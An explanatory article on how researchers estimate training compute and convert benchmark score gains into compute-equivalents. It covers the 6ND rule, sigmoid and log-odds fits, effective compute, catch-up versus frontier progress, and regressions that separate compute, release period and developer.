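# Relating benchmark scores to training compute across model generations

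## Training compute, benchmark scores and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. Since 2018, developers of large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have increased it enormously, and the models' scores on standard tests (benchmarks) have climbed. Researchers plot scores against compute to try to work out how much of a new model's gain came from extra compute and how much from better methods. They usually express the gain from better methods as an amount of compute. For example, a new model might score as well as the old design would have with twenty times more operations. Repeating this comparison across many models and years gives a rate at which methods improve. Published estimates of this rate vary widely. When Anson Ho collected them in February 2026 for the newsletter of Epoch AI,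 a research institute that keeps databases on AI models, the error bars ran from about 1.1 times to 300 times a year.

### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. Many chips perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, and some authors count that as one operation, so their totals are half as large. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its model database, counts it as two.

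Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Post-training covers everything afterwards. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes post-training for Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released openly that year, as fine-tuning on example instructions and then on human preferences between answers. Developers rarely publish how much compute post-training took, so most figures for training compute effectively cover only pretraining.

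For pretraining there is a simple way to count. A language model consists mostly of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. This is the forward pass. In training, a backward pass follows, in which the computer works out how the model's error would change with each parameter. It costs about twice as much, because each layer needs gradients (rates of change) for its inputs as well as its parameters; *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-generating model, sets out the derivation. Two operations forward and four backward give six per parameter per token:

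training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, both used this count.

Meta reports that its largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of multiplying their product by six gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta's figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵. The rule omits attention, the step in which the model combines information from different tokens. *CWM* estimates that attention takes 6 × S × d × L operations per token, where S is the length of the text sequence, d the width of the model and L the number of layers. With Llama's values (8,192 tokens, a width of 16,384 and 126 layers), this is about 10¹¹ operations per token, compared with 2.4 × 10¹² for the parameters. The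 rule therefore underestimates compute by about 4%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in this field.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters, because the model routes each token through only a few of its many blocks. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for any given token, and 17 trillion training tokens. The correct product is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ and wrongly suggest that Trinity Large took more compute than Llama's flagship. The ratio of total to active parameters is similar in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active.

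When a developer publishes neither N nor D, it may still be possible to estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the run achieved. OpenAI disclosed that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. At a peak of 125 trillion operations a second and an assumed 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* suggests 30% as the default for large language models; Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama.

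Some developers also keep the hardware secret. Epoch can then estimate training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models with known compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the undisclosed model's score. These estimates can't be used to study how scores depend on compute, because they already assume that relationship, and Epoch tells users of its database to exclude them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) proposes estimating a closed model's parameter count from how much factual knowledge it holds, which would give N but not D. Any of these figures may be far off. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which relies on secondhand reports, has an uncertainty of about a factor of 31 in either direction.

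Plots of benchmark scores against training compute put compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal steps are multiplications by the same factor. One reason is legibility. The models listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) range from 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (the smallest version of Google's LaMDA) to 2.5 × 10²⁴ (the largest version of Google's PaLM), and on a linear axis most of them would be bunched near zero. The better reason is that capability seems to rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by combining results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. On that trend, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP adds about as much capability as going from 10²³ to 10²⁴, but takes ten times as many additional operations.

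### Loss, scores and log-odds

During pretraining, developers track the loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Its perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, would be 4, the same as if it always predicted four equally likely tokens.

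Loss falls with scale in a regular way. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) starts from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The term with N shrinks as the model grows, and the term with D shrinks as the training text grows. E stays the same however much compute is used, because text is not fully predictable.

Few people care about next-token prediction for its own sake, so models are mostly compared on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking them. The score is usually the share the model gets right. MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. On a test with four options, a model that guesses at random will score about 25%. Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can be expected to reach. For example, if 5% of the answer key were wrong,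 a flawless model would score about 95%.

Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve between floor and ceiling as compute grows. They stay flat while nearly all the questions are too hard, then climb, and flatten again when few hard questions remain. The standard formula for this curve is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Ho and Denain's team model every score as σ(steepness × (capability − difficulty)), giving each AI model one capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

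Score gains are hard to compare along a sigmoid because a ten-point gain in the middle isn't equivalent to a ten-point gain near the top. Converting scores to log-odds makes them easier to compare by turning the curve into a straight line. The log-odds of a score s are ln(s/(1 − s)), the inverse of the sigmoid. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about 1, 88% about 2 and 95% about 3. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4, while going from 90% to 99% adds 2.4, six times as much, though the raw gain is a point smaller. On a four-option test, the formula must be adjusted for the 25% expected from guessing. It becomes ln((s − 0.25)/(1 − s)), and the midpoint moves up to 62.5%. Without this adjustment, the line bends at the bottom, where weak models are only guessing.

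Meta forecast its flagship model's score on the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, by predicting loss from compute and then score from loss. It trained small models using up to 10²² FLOP and fitted a straight line relating compute to the loss on the correct answers. It then fitted a sigmoid relating that loss to the share of questions answered correctly, adding the older Llama 2 models at this step. The forecast for a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP was only slightly too low. However, Meta was predicting its own next model, and compute predicts scores much less well across developers, who use different data and designs.

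### Effective compute

A developer's recipe is everything it chooses apart from the amount of compute: the architecture, the training method, the data, and the split of compute between parameters and tokens. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, models trained with one recipe at several sizes form a rising line. A better recipe reaches each level of capability with less compute, so its line lies further left. The horizontal distance between the two lines gives the compute efficiency gain. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, this gain is a factor, such as 4. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this factor.

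Suppose that capability rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and that a new recipe is 4 times as efficient as the old one.

| Run | Recipe | Training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute (FLOP) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | old | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 100 |
| B | old | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 107 |
| C | new | 1 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 106 |
| D | new | 5 × 10²⁴ | 20 × 10²⁴ | 113 |

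Five times more compute and a recipe 4 times better give 20 times the effective compute. The factors multiply, and the points add.

Researchers have to do this calculation in reverse. They observe that the scores of runs A and D differ by 13 points. Under the old recipe, a 13-point gain would have taken 20 times more compute, and this factor is the gain's compute-equivalent. The developer used only 5 times more compute, so the recipe must account for the remaining factor of 4. Most estimates of algorithmic progress from benchmark scores use some version of this division, and they depend heavily on the assumed slope. If the slope were 5 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 10, the same 13 points would be equivalent to 400 times more compute, and the recipe would account for a factor of 80.

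Ho and colleagues write the line as capability = k × ln(training compute) + b, where the compute slope k is the line's steepness and the efficiency offset b is the part of capability that compute does not explain. A recipe that raises b by Δb without changing k has an efficiency gain of e^(Δb/k). This assumes that the old and new lines are parallel. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with the size of the run (scale dependence), and no single number describes it. Ho and colleagues say they lack the data to test the assumption.

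In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold, which means better methods alone had doubled effective compute every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that this result depends on the benchmark and the threshold. With an easy threshold, early models need only a little more compute to reach it, so better methods seem to matter little. With a hard one, an early model might need almost unlimited compute, so better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises the same problem of how to define a "level of performance".

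The yearly growth of the efficiency gain is usually called algorithmic progress, which is misleading because the gain also includes the contribution of better data. Ho notes in his newsletter essay that at tenfold a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a millionfold improvement, yet the two designs don't look a million times different. He suspects that data explains much of the improvement and scale dependence a good part of the rest, though he isn't convinced that these fully account for it. Meta's account of Llama 3 is consistent with this, since Llama 3's architecture barely differs from Llama 2's and the company credits its gains mainly to better and more varied data and to scale. Tokenization also matters. Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters of English, against 3.17 for Llama 2, so the same number of operations covers 24% more text.

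### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Aaron Scher's *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of efficiency gain. One, catch-up progress, is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. The AlexNet result is an example. Anyone with release dates, scores and compute estimates can measure catch-up progress directly.

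Frontier progress measures how much further a given amount of compute goes with this year's recipe than with last year's, for the most capable models at each date. Measuring it properly would require knowing how last year's recipe would have performed with this year's compute, and usually nobody ran that experiment. The common substitute is to train models of different sizes on one recipe and extrapolate how performance changes with compute.

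Catch-up progress can be faster, largely because of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Suppose a small laboratory distils run D and reaches 113 points with a tenth of the FLOP. That is tenfold catch-up progress, but it doesn't bring a score of 120 any closer. The FLOP count also excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Followers also benefit from knowing that the result is achievable.

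To predict what happens to capability if spending on chips slows, forecasters need to know how much of past progress came from recipes. Regulators have also used training compute to set legal duties. The EU's AI Act does so for general-purpose models, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Fast catch-up makes such thresholds less effective, because a later developer can match the capability while staying well below them. The numbers also bear on the debate over automated AI research. If AI systems took over the work of improving recipes, effective compute could keep growing with a fixed stock of chips, and each better model would speed up the search for the next. Ho thinks faster measured progress makes such a runaway more plausible. But if the large gains appear only when developers also scale up their training runs, chips remain the bottleneck.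 On balance, he now considers a runaway less likely than he did before he looked into the evidence.

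## Fitting benchmark scores as a sigmoid of log training compute

Converting a benchmark score into an amount of compute requires a curve that relates the two. The simplest approach is to plot every model's score against the logarithm of its training compute, for each benchmark separately, and fit a sigmoid. David Owen of Epoch AI made an early systematic attempt, summarised in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), and published a paper on it in 2024. He used 11 architectures at 36 model sizes, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. The scores came from MMLU and from BIG-Bench, a collection of about 200 varied language tasks.

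### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

Owen first used a scaling law to predict each model's loss from its parameter count and number of training tokens. He expressed that loss as "scaled compute", the compute that would have produced it with the best possible split between parameters and tokens. A model with too many parameters for its training text therefore has less scaled compute than its developer used. He then fitted a sigmoid relating loss, in these units, to benchmark score, instead of fitting scores to raw compute. He kept the curves simple because most tasks had only tens of data points.

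To test the curves, Owen held back the largest models, fitted them to the rest, and predicted the missing scores. On BIG-Bench Hard, a subset of the harder tasks, the predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points over one order of magnitude of compute, and the error grew with longer extrapolations. On individual BIG-Bench tasks, the average error was 18 points. Owen could predict over half of these tasks with less than 10% error, but his predictions for some, particularly multiple-choice tasks, were far off.

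Performance on a single task often goes from near chance to mostly correct over a narrow range of compute, and smaller models' scores are little help in predicting where this will happen. Different tasks improve at different points, so their average rises smoothly. Averaging also cancels some of the prediction errors, because some tasks improve sooner than predicted and others later. If the errors on the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard were independent and about 18 points each, the average would be off by about 4 points (18 divided by the square root of 23). The actual error is 6 points, which suggests that the errors are partly shared across tasks, as they would be if some models were generally better or worse than their compute implies.

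Owen extrapolated that models would pass 80% on BIG-Bench, which he took as human level, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance of reaching that score by 5 × 10²⁶. A forecast like this assumes that training recipes stay roughly as good as those in the sample.

Mixing developers explains only part of the error on single tasks. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) avoided this mixing by training 16 small models with one architecture and one data mixture, then predicting the scores of two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, built the same way. The small models took about 1% of the compute of the large ones. On four tasks the predictions came within about 2 points. On the ARC Challenge, the science test that Meta had forecast for Llama 3, they were 10 and 11 points too low. The test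 has 1,172 questions, so luck in which questions it contains should account for only a point or two. Bhagia and colleagues attribute the miss to overestimating the loss and then underestimating the score for a given loss. Scores on this test also varied more between neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies from the same training run).

Forecasts are more accurate when the target model's training compute is close to that of the fitted models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy for models with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error of less than 3 points, after excluding runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. On the benchmark tested in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts were useful only when the largest fitted model was within about two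 orders of magnitude of the target. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Patel, Reddy and colleagues cite work by Lourie and colleagues finding that only a minority of task-level scaling laws extrapolate reliably. Their own method, which measures how well a model anticipates each step of an expert's written solution, roughly halved the forecasting error over an 18-fold range of compute.

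The two-step method's parameters are also specific to one benchmark and one model family, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) points out. A curve fitted to MMLU therefore can't convert a score on another test.

### Separate efficiencies for each model family

Owen fit one curve to models from many developers. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) also uses public models, nearly 100 of them, but lets the curve differ between families. A family is a set of models trained the same way at several sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The main analysis covers 77 models in 21 families, all pretrained without further fine-tuning.

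They started with a table of each model's scores on standard benchmarks and ran a principal component analysis. This finds the few weighted combinations of benchmarks that capture most of the differences between models. One combination, which works as a general ability score, captured nearly 80% of the variation. Three captured about 97%, the other two leaning towards reasoning and programming. For each family they then fitted a line:

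capability = θ × log(training compute) + ν

Ruan and colleagues used the same line as Ho and colleagues, but gave each model family its own slope θ as well as its own offset ν. Within families, compute accounted for over 90% of the variation (R² above 0.9). To predict scores on a new benchmark, Ruan and colleagues fitted a sigmoid from the capability measures to the score.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fits sigmoid curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and tests them on the 30 larger ones. On tasks that had seemed to appear suddenly at scale, such as multiplying two-digit numbers, a capability measure derived from standard benchmarks predicted scores much better than training compute did. Compute fit even the smaller models poorly, probably because the same number of FLOP produces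 different capability in different model families. The paper also makes predictions for models that didn't exist yet, and reports that they held up when checked four months later against 20 new releases, including Llama 3.1 405B.

One step in their method produces compute-equivalents directly. They ask how much compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match a given model, and call the answer Llama-2-equivalent FLOP:

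log(equivalent compute) = (P − b) / w

P is the model's predicted log-odds on the benchmark, and w and b are the slope and offset of the Llama 2 line. The calculation is the same as in the example of runs A and D, with Llama 2 as the old recipe.

That line is fitted to only three Llama 2 sizes, which span a tenfold range of training compute, from 8.4 × 10²² to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used about 45 times more compute than the largest of them, so its equivalent lies far outside the observed range for Llama 2. At that distance, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the equivalent. A reference family with a different slope would also give a different answer. These problems matter a lot for anyone who wants to quote the equivalents as measurements, but little for Ruan and colleagues, who wanted to forecast scores and use the equivalents mainly to label the axis of their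 plots.

### Fitting the upper boundary

Leaderboards now list thousands of models, most of them fine-tuned by someone other than the original developer. Many are built on the same base model and so share its pretraining compute, but their scores differ widely. A curve fitted through the middle of these scores describes the typical uploaded model, which may have been carelessly fine-tuned.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, instead estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute, which they call the capability boundary. They fitted a separate curve for each benchmark, using a sigmoid with an adjustable floor and ceiling that cannot fall as compute rises. Their data cover about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models, and about 2,400 more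 that they evaluated themselves, with release dates from 2022 to 2026. The six benchmarks test instruction following (IFEval), hard mathematics (MATH Level 5), graduate-level science (GPQA), broad professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro), multi-step reasoning (MuSR) and the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard.

An ordinary fit minimises squared errors, which treats a point above the curve the same as one equally far below, so the curve settles near the average. Zhang and colleagues used the pinball loss, which charges 0.98 for every point of score by which a model lies above the curve and 0.02 for every point by which it lies below. Suppose 100 models share the same compute. Raising the curve slightly saves 0.98 for each model above it and costs 0.02 for each model below it. The two balance when 2 models are above and 98 below, so that is where the curve stops. (They round off the kink in the loss where the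 error is zero, which makes the fitting easier and hardly changes the result.)

The 98th percentile score at each compute level is preferable to the maximum, which tends to rise with the number of entries even if nobody is getting better at training. A single outlier can also distort the maximum. One fine-tune of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues don't try to establish the cause, but mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked questions as possibilities. A case like this has little effect on the 98th percentile. The percentile still depends on which models people upload, however, since many low-effort fine-tunes would lower it.

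The estimated boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP is 83% on IFEval, 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA. To test whether these boundaries last, Zhang and colleagues split the leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period, and tested it on the next. If a boundary still holds, 98% of the newer models should lie at or below it. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of that. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many newer models scored above the boundary, mainly in the earliest comparison. Adding newer models raised the mathematics boundary mainly at the high-compute end, with little sign of a general improvement among small models. The improvement therefore depended on scale and was not a leftward shift of the whole curve.

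These results are useful, but they are weaker than 7,000 models and a 2% error make them sound. A flat line that ignores compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. Compute clearly helps, but a fairly good result on this test is easy to get. The models are also far from independent evidence about compute. In the four leaderboard periods, only 26 base models had ten or more derivatives in any period, and the more than 600 entries descended from Llama 3 8B all have the same compute value. The tests across periods cover only levels of compute that both periods share, so they don't show how well the curve would extrapolate to a bigger run.

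### Converting a score into compute

Once there is a curve, the conversion takes one line. If the log-odds of the score rise by a fixed amount (the slope) for each tenfold increase in compute, then:

compute-equivalent = 10^(gain in log-odds / slope)

A slope of 0.8 is used here for illustration and is realistic for at least one test. Epoch AI finds that scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest version of GPQA, rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. Going from 40% to 52% adds 0.8 log-odds after correcting for guessing among four options. Part of that rise may come from better training methods, because the largest models also tend to be newer. Some researchers therefore include release dates in the fit.

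On a test where guessing doesn't help, raising the score from 50% to 73% adds 0.99 log-odds. At a slope of 0.8 log-odds per order of magnitude of compute, that takes 1.24 orders of magnitude, or about 18 times the compute. Going from 97% to 99% adds 1.12 log-odds, or 1.40 orders of magnitude, which is about 25 times the compute. The 2-point gain takes more compute than the 23-point gain because the sigmoid flattens near 100%.

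By the same formula, a 6-point error in Owen's back-tests corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute near the middle of the curve, and an 18-point error to a factor of nearly 9. The larger error is as big as many of the yearly efficiency gains that researchers hope to measure. Converting a score on one narrow task into compute is therefore too rough to be much use, even in the middle of the curve, where the conversion works best.

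The result also depends on which curve the model is compared with. Suppose the average model at some level of compute scores 40% and the boundary is at 60%. The difference is 0.81 log-odds, or about ten times the compute at this slope. A model that scores 60% therefore looks as though it had ten times its actual compute when compared with the average curve, but its score is what the boundary curve predicts. A study that switched curves between generations would add or remove an apparent tenfold gain without any change in the models.

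For a similar reason, the stable boundaries that Zhang and colleagues found on those four benchmarks are weak evidence that recipes stopped improving. Consecutive periods were only about three months apart. If recipes became three times as efficient every year, they would become about 1.3 times as efficient in a quarter, which would raise a mid-range score by only about 2 points. A shift that small could fall within the error they report.

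### Scores near the floor or the ceiling

The conversion from score to compute is unreliable at the ends of the curve. The examples below show how a one-point error in the new model's score changes three compute-equivalents, again with a slope of 0.8.

| Change in score | Compute-equivalent | New score 1 point lower | New score 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 18 times | 15 times | 20 times |
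| 97% to 99% | 25 times | 3.3 times | unlimited |
| 1% to 3% | 25 times | 8 times | 59 times |

A one-point error in a benchmark score barely changes its log-odds in the middle of the sigmoid but changes them a lot near the top, because log-odds go to infinity as the score approaches 100%. On a test with 1,000 questions, ten questions are enough to move a score from 98% to 99%.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key make scores near 100% even harder to convert into compute. If half a percent of the key is wrong, the curve should level off at 99.5%, and the log-odds become ln(s/(0.995 − s)). With the slope unchanged, going from 97% to 99% then requires about 109 times the compute instead of 25, while going from 50% to 73% still requires about 18 times. Nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks to within half a percentage point, so we can't tell whether 25 or 109 is right.

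Near chance, luck and formatting can affect scores more than ability does. Epoch AI finds that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP struggle to beat chance on GPQA Diamond, and that some do worse than chance because they fail to follow the question format. Mistral 7B, for example, scored 14%, while guessing gives 25%. Log-odds corrected for guessing are undefined for scores below 25%, so Mistral 7B has no compute-equivalent. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored slightly above chance, at 33%, with a listed standard deviation of 3.3 points. With a slope of 0.8, the range from one standard deviation below that score to one above covers a factor of about 17 in compute.

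When all the fitted scores are near zero, they also don't determine the sigmoid's slope, because a steep curve that is about to rise fits them as well as one that will stay flat for another thousandfold increase in compute. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted sigmoids to the smallest members of several model families and predicted the scores of the largest. On AIME, a mathematics competition, a sigmoid fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models that scored near zero predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

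A second example is Delphi, a set of models trained on one data recipe at different sizes. Every Delphi model below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although their training compute varied more than 300-fold. You can therefore infer almost nothing about a model's compute from a score of 1%. The 10²³ FLOP model scored 25.9%, and an ordinary curve fitted to models of up to 10²² FLOP underpredicted this by 12 points.

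Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier in small steps, for example by showing the model a growing part of a worked solution, so that weak models get some questions right. How their scores rise with more help indicates how they would rise with more compute. Across several model families and benchmarks, this cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. The method requires worked solutions and new evaluations of every model, so it can't improve comparisons that rely on published scores.

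The sigmoid also flattens near the top, as a benchmark saturates. Converting a score gain into equivalent compute involves dividing by the slope, so when the slope is close to zero, even a trivial gain converts to an enormous amount. On the older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Zhang and colleagues found that all six benchmarks had saturated by the third of the four periods they compared. By then, more compute brought little or no improvement on any of them except MMLU. They suspect that the tests were too old or that models had seen the questions in training.

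Even when a benchmark has room for improvement, converting a score gain into an equivalent increase in scale can give absurd results if the slope changes over time. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the boundary against parameter count and release date. On MATH Level 5, the estimated boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% over the period of their data, a gain of 6.2 log-odds. The fitted slope rose from 0.25 to 0.76 log-odds per unit of log size. If those are natural logarithms, the later slope implies that the gain is equivalent to making the model about 3,600 times larger. The earlier slope implies a model about 66 billion times larger, which is far too large to build. On MMLU-Pro the earlier slope was 0.00, so the equivalent size is undefined. These figures use parameter counts rather than FLOP, but dividing the gain by the slope works the same way for both.

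How much mathematics scores rise with compute is unsettled, even on current tests. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that MATH Level 5 scores rise about 17 points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute, a steeper but much noisier trend than on GPQA Diamond. In public leaderboard data for frontier models, Zhang and colleagues saw no pattern between compute and MATH Level 5 scores, though they did see one for GPQA Diamond.

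For a single benchmark, the conversion from scores to compute is somewhat reliable only when both scores are well away from the floor and the ceiling, and models with known compute cover the range in between. Few benchmarks meet these conditions for long. Models from three years ago score near chance on a test hard enough to separate this year's models, while current models score close to the ceiling on tests that separated the older ones. A comparison across several generations therefore has to combine benchmarks of different difficulty.

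## Regressions that separate compute, release date and developer

A curve of score against compute lumps together all the other reasons models differ. A 2025 model that scores above the curve may do so because of methods the whole field has adopted since 2023, or because of something only its developer knows. A regression can estimate these two effects separately. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, ran one on the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

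Most of the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard. To include closed models and more of the largest open ones, Mertens and colleagues added 87 models from a leaderboard kept by TIGER Lab, which created MMLU-Pro. They collected token counts by hand from papers and model pages, and calculated compute as 6 × N × D. A fine-tuned model generally takes its token count from its base model, and 770 models on the leaderboard share 211 base models.

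The regression equation is:

log-odds of score = β₀ + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + residual

Here β₀ is a constant and β is the gain in log-odds from ten times more compute. The period term is a single number for all models released in the same period. The periods are October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. The first is set to zero, so the other two numbers measure improvement since then. The developer term likewise has one number for each of ten major developers and for each of two groups of other developers, with small other developers set to zero. Both terms use dummy variables. The residual is what the other terms leave unexplained for each model. Ho and colleagues put everything except compute into one efficiency offset, b, which this equation splits into period, developer and model.

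### From a coefficient to a compute factor

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times more compute would take a model from 50% to 69%, after correcting for guessing. The coefficient for the last period is 0.69. At equal compute, a model from that period therefore has log-odds 0.69 higher than one from the first. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have needed 0.69/0.79 = 0.88 orders of magnitude more of it, or about 7.5 times as much. The conversion is the one used for score gains, with the coefficient in place of the gain:

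compute factor = 10^(coefficient / β)

The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so a factor of 7.5 is about 3.5 times a year. But the coefficient for the middle period is 0.70, slightly higher than for the last. Taken literally, these coefficients imply that effective compute rose nearly eightfold in less than a year and then stopped rising. The standard errors (0.18 and 0.13) are large enough that some later improvement is possible. Still, Zhang and colleagues also found little change in MMLU-Pro results from mid-2024, though they used much of the same leaderboard data.

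The developer coefficients convert in the same way. DeepSeek's is 0.28, which makes it 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the small developers. Meta's factor is about 4.8, Google's about 6.2, Microsoft's 60.5, and Nvidia's slightly higher. Microsoft and Nvidia both released many small models, some distilled from larger ones, which makes the two companies look more efficient.

The factors for the best-known closed developers are very uncertain. OpenAI's is about 10, with a one-standard-error range of 1.4 to 79, and the ranges for Anthropic and xAI are similarly wide. The comparison with small developers also has some selection bias. Seven of the ten major developers qualified partly by having a model that scored above 30%, so a company that trained many models badly would not have made the list.

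Even models from the same company differ a lot in compute efficiency. After accounting for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. At equal compute, that gap is roughly the difference between scoring 65% and 35%. The researchers suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as causes. Some of the 41-fold gap may instead come from errors in the compute figures, which also end up in the residual.

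Both the shared gain and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles are larger on mathematics. Repeating the analysis with 785 models and MATH Level 5, Mertens and colleagues estimated a shared gain of 11 times, or about 4.5 times a year, and a gap of 186 times. Post-training probably explains part of this. Zhang and colleagues found that base models score close to the best fine-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, but far below them on MATH Level 5. Mathematics scores therefore depend much more than MMLU-Pro scores on post-training, which adds little to training compute.

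### Why compute explains 32% of one thing and 88% of another

MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short summary from the authors' research group, attributes 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to scale alone. Yet across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. The two figures differ because they come from separate calculations.

The 32% is a share of variation. The full regression has an R² of 0.53, so it accounts for 53% of the variation in log-odds between models. To divide this among compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory. It adds the explanatory variables in every possible order and averages how much each one raises R².

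Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation in scores, release date alone explains 20%, and both together explain 45%. Compute adds 40 points if it enters the regression first and 25 if it enters second, so its share is the average, 32.5. Release date adds 20 or 5, so its share is 12.5. This method evenly splits the 15 points that either variable could explain, which is a fair convention but doesn't show which variable caused them.

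In the real data, compute explains 32 percentage points of the variation in scores, release period explains only about 3, and developer identity accounts for most of the remaining explained variation. The other 47% is unexplained. Compute could hardly explain much more in this sample, because hundreds of fine-tuned models have the same compute as other models but different scores. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45%. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu (2025) found that adding other design decisions to model size and token count improved score predictions by 3 to 28% in relative terms, so some of the unexplained variation probably reflects choices that a richer regression could include.

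The frontier figure is compute's share of the summed terms behind the score of a period's best model. That share is 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The period and developer terms never exceed about 1.4 log-odds, while each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, so compute accounts for most of the score of a model trained with an extreme amount of it.

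These percentages also depend on the compute level chosen as the starting point, because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. Starting from 10¹⁸ FLOP reproduces both published shares, while starting from 10²¹ FLOP with the same regression would give about 62% and 84%.

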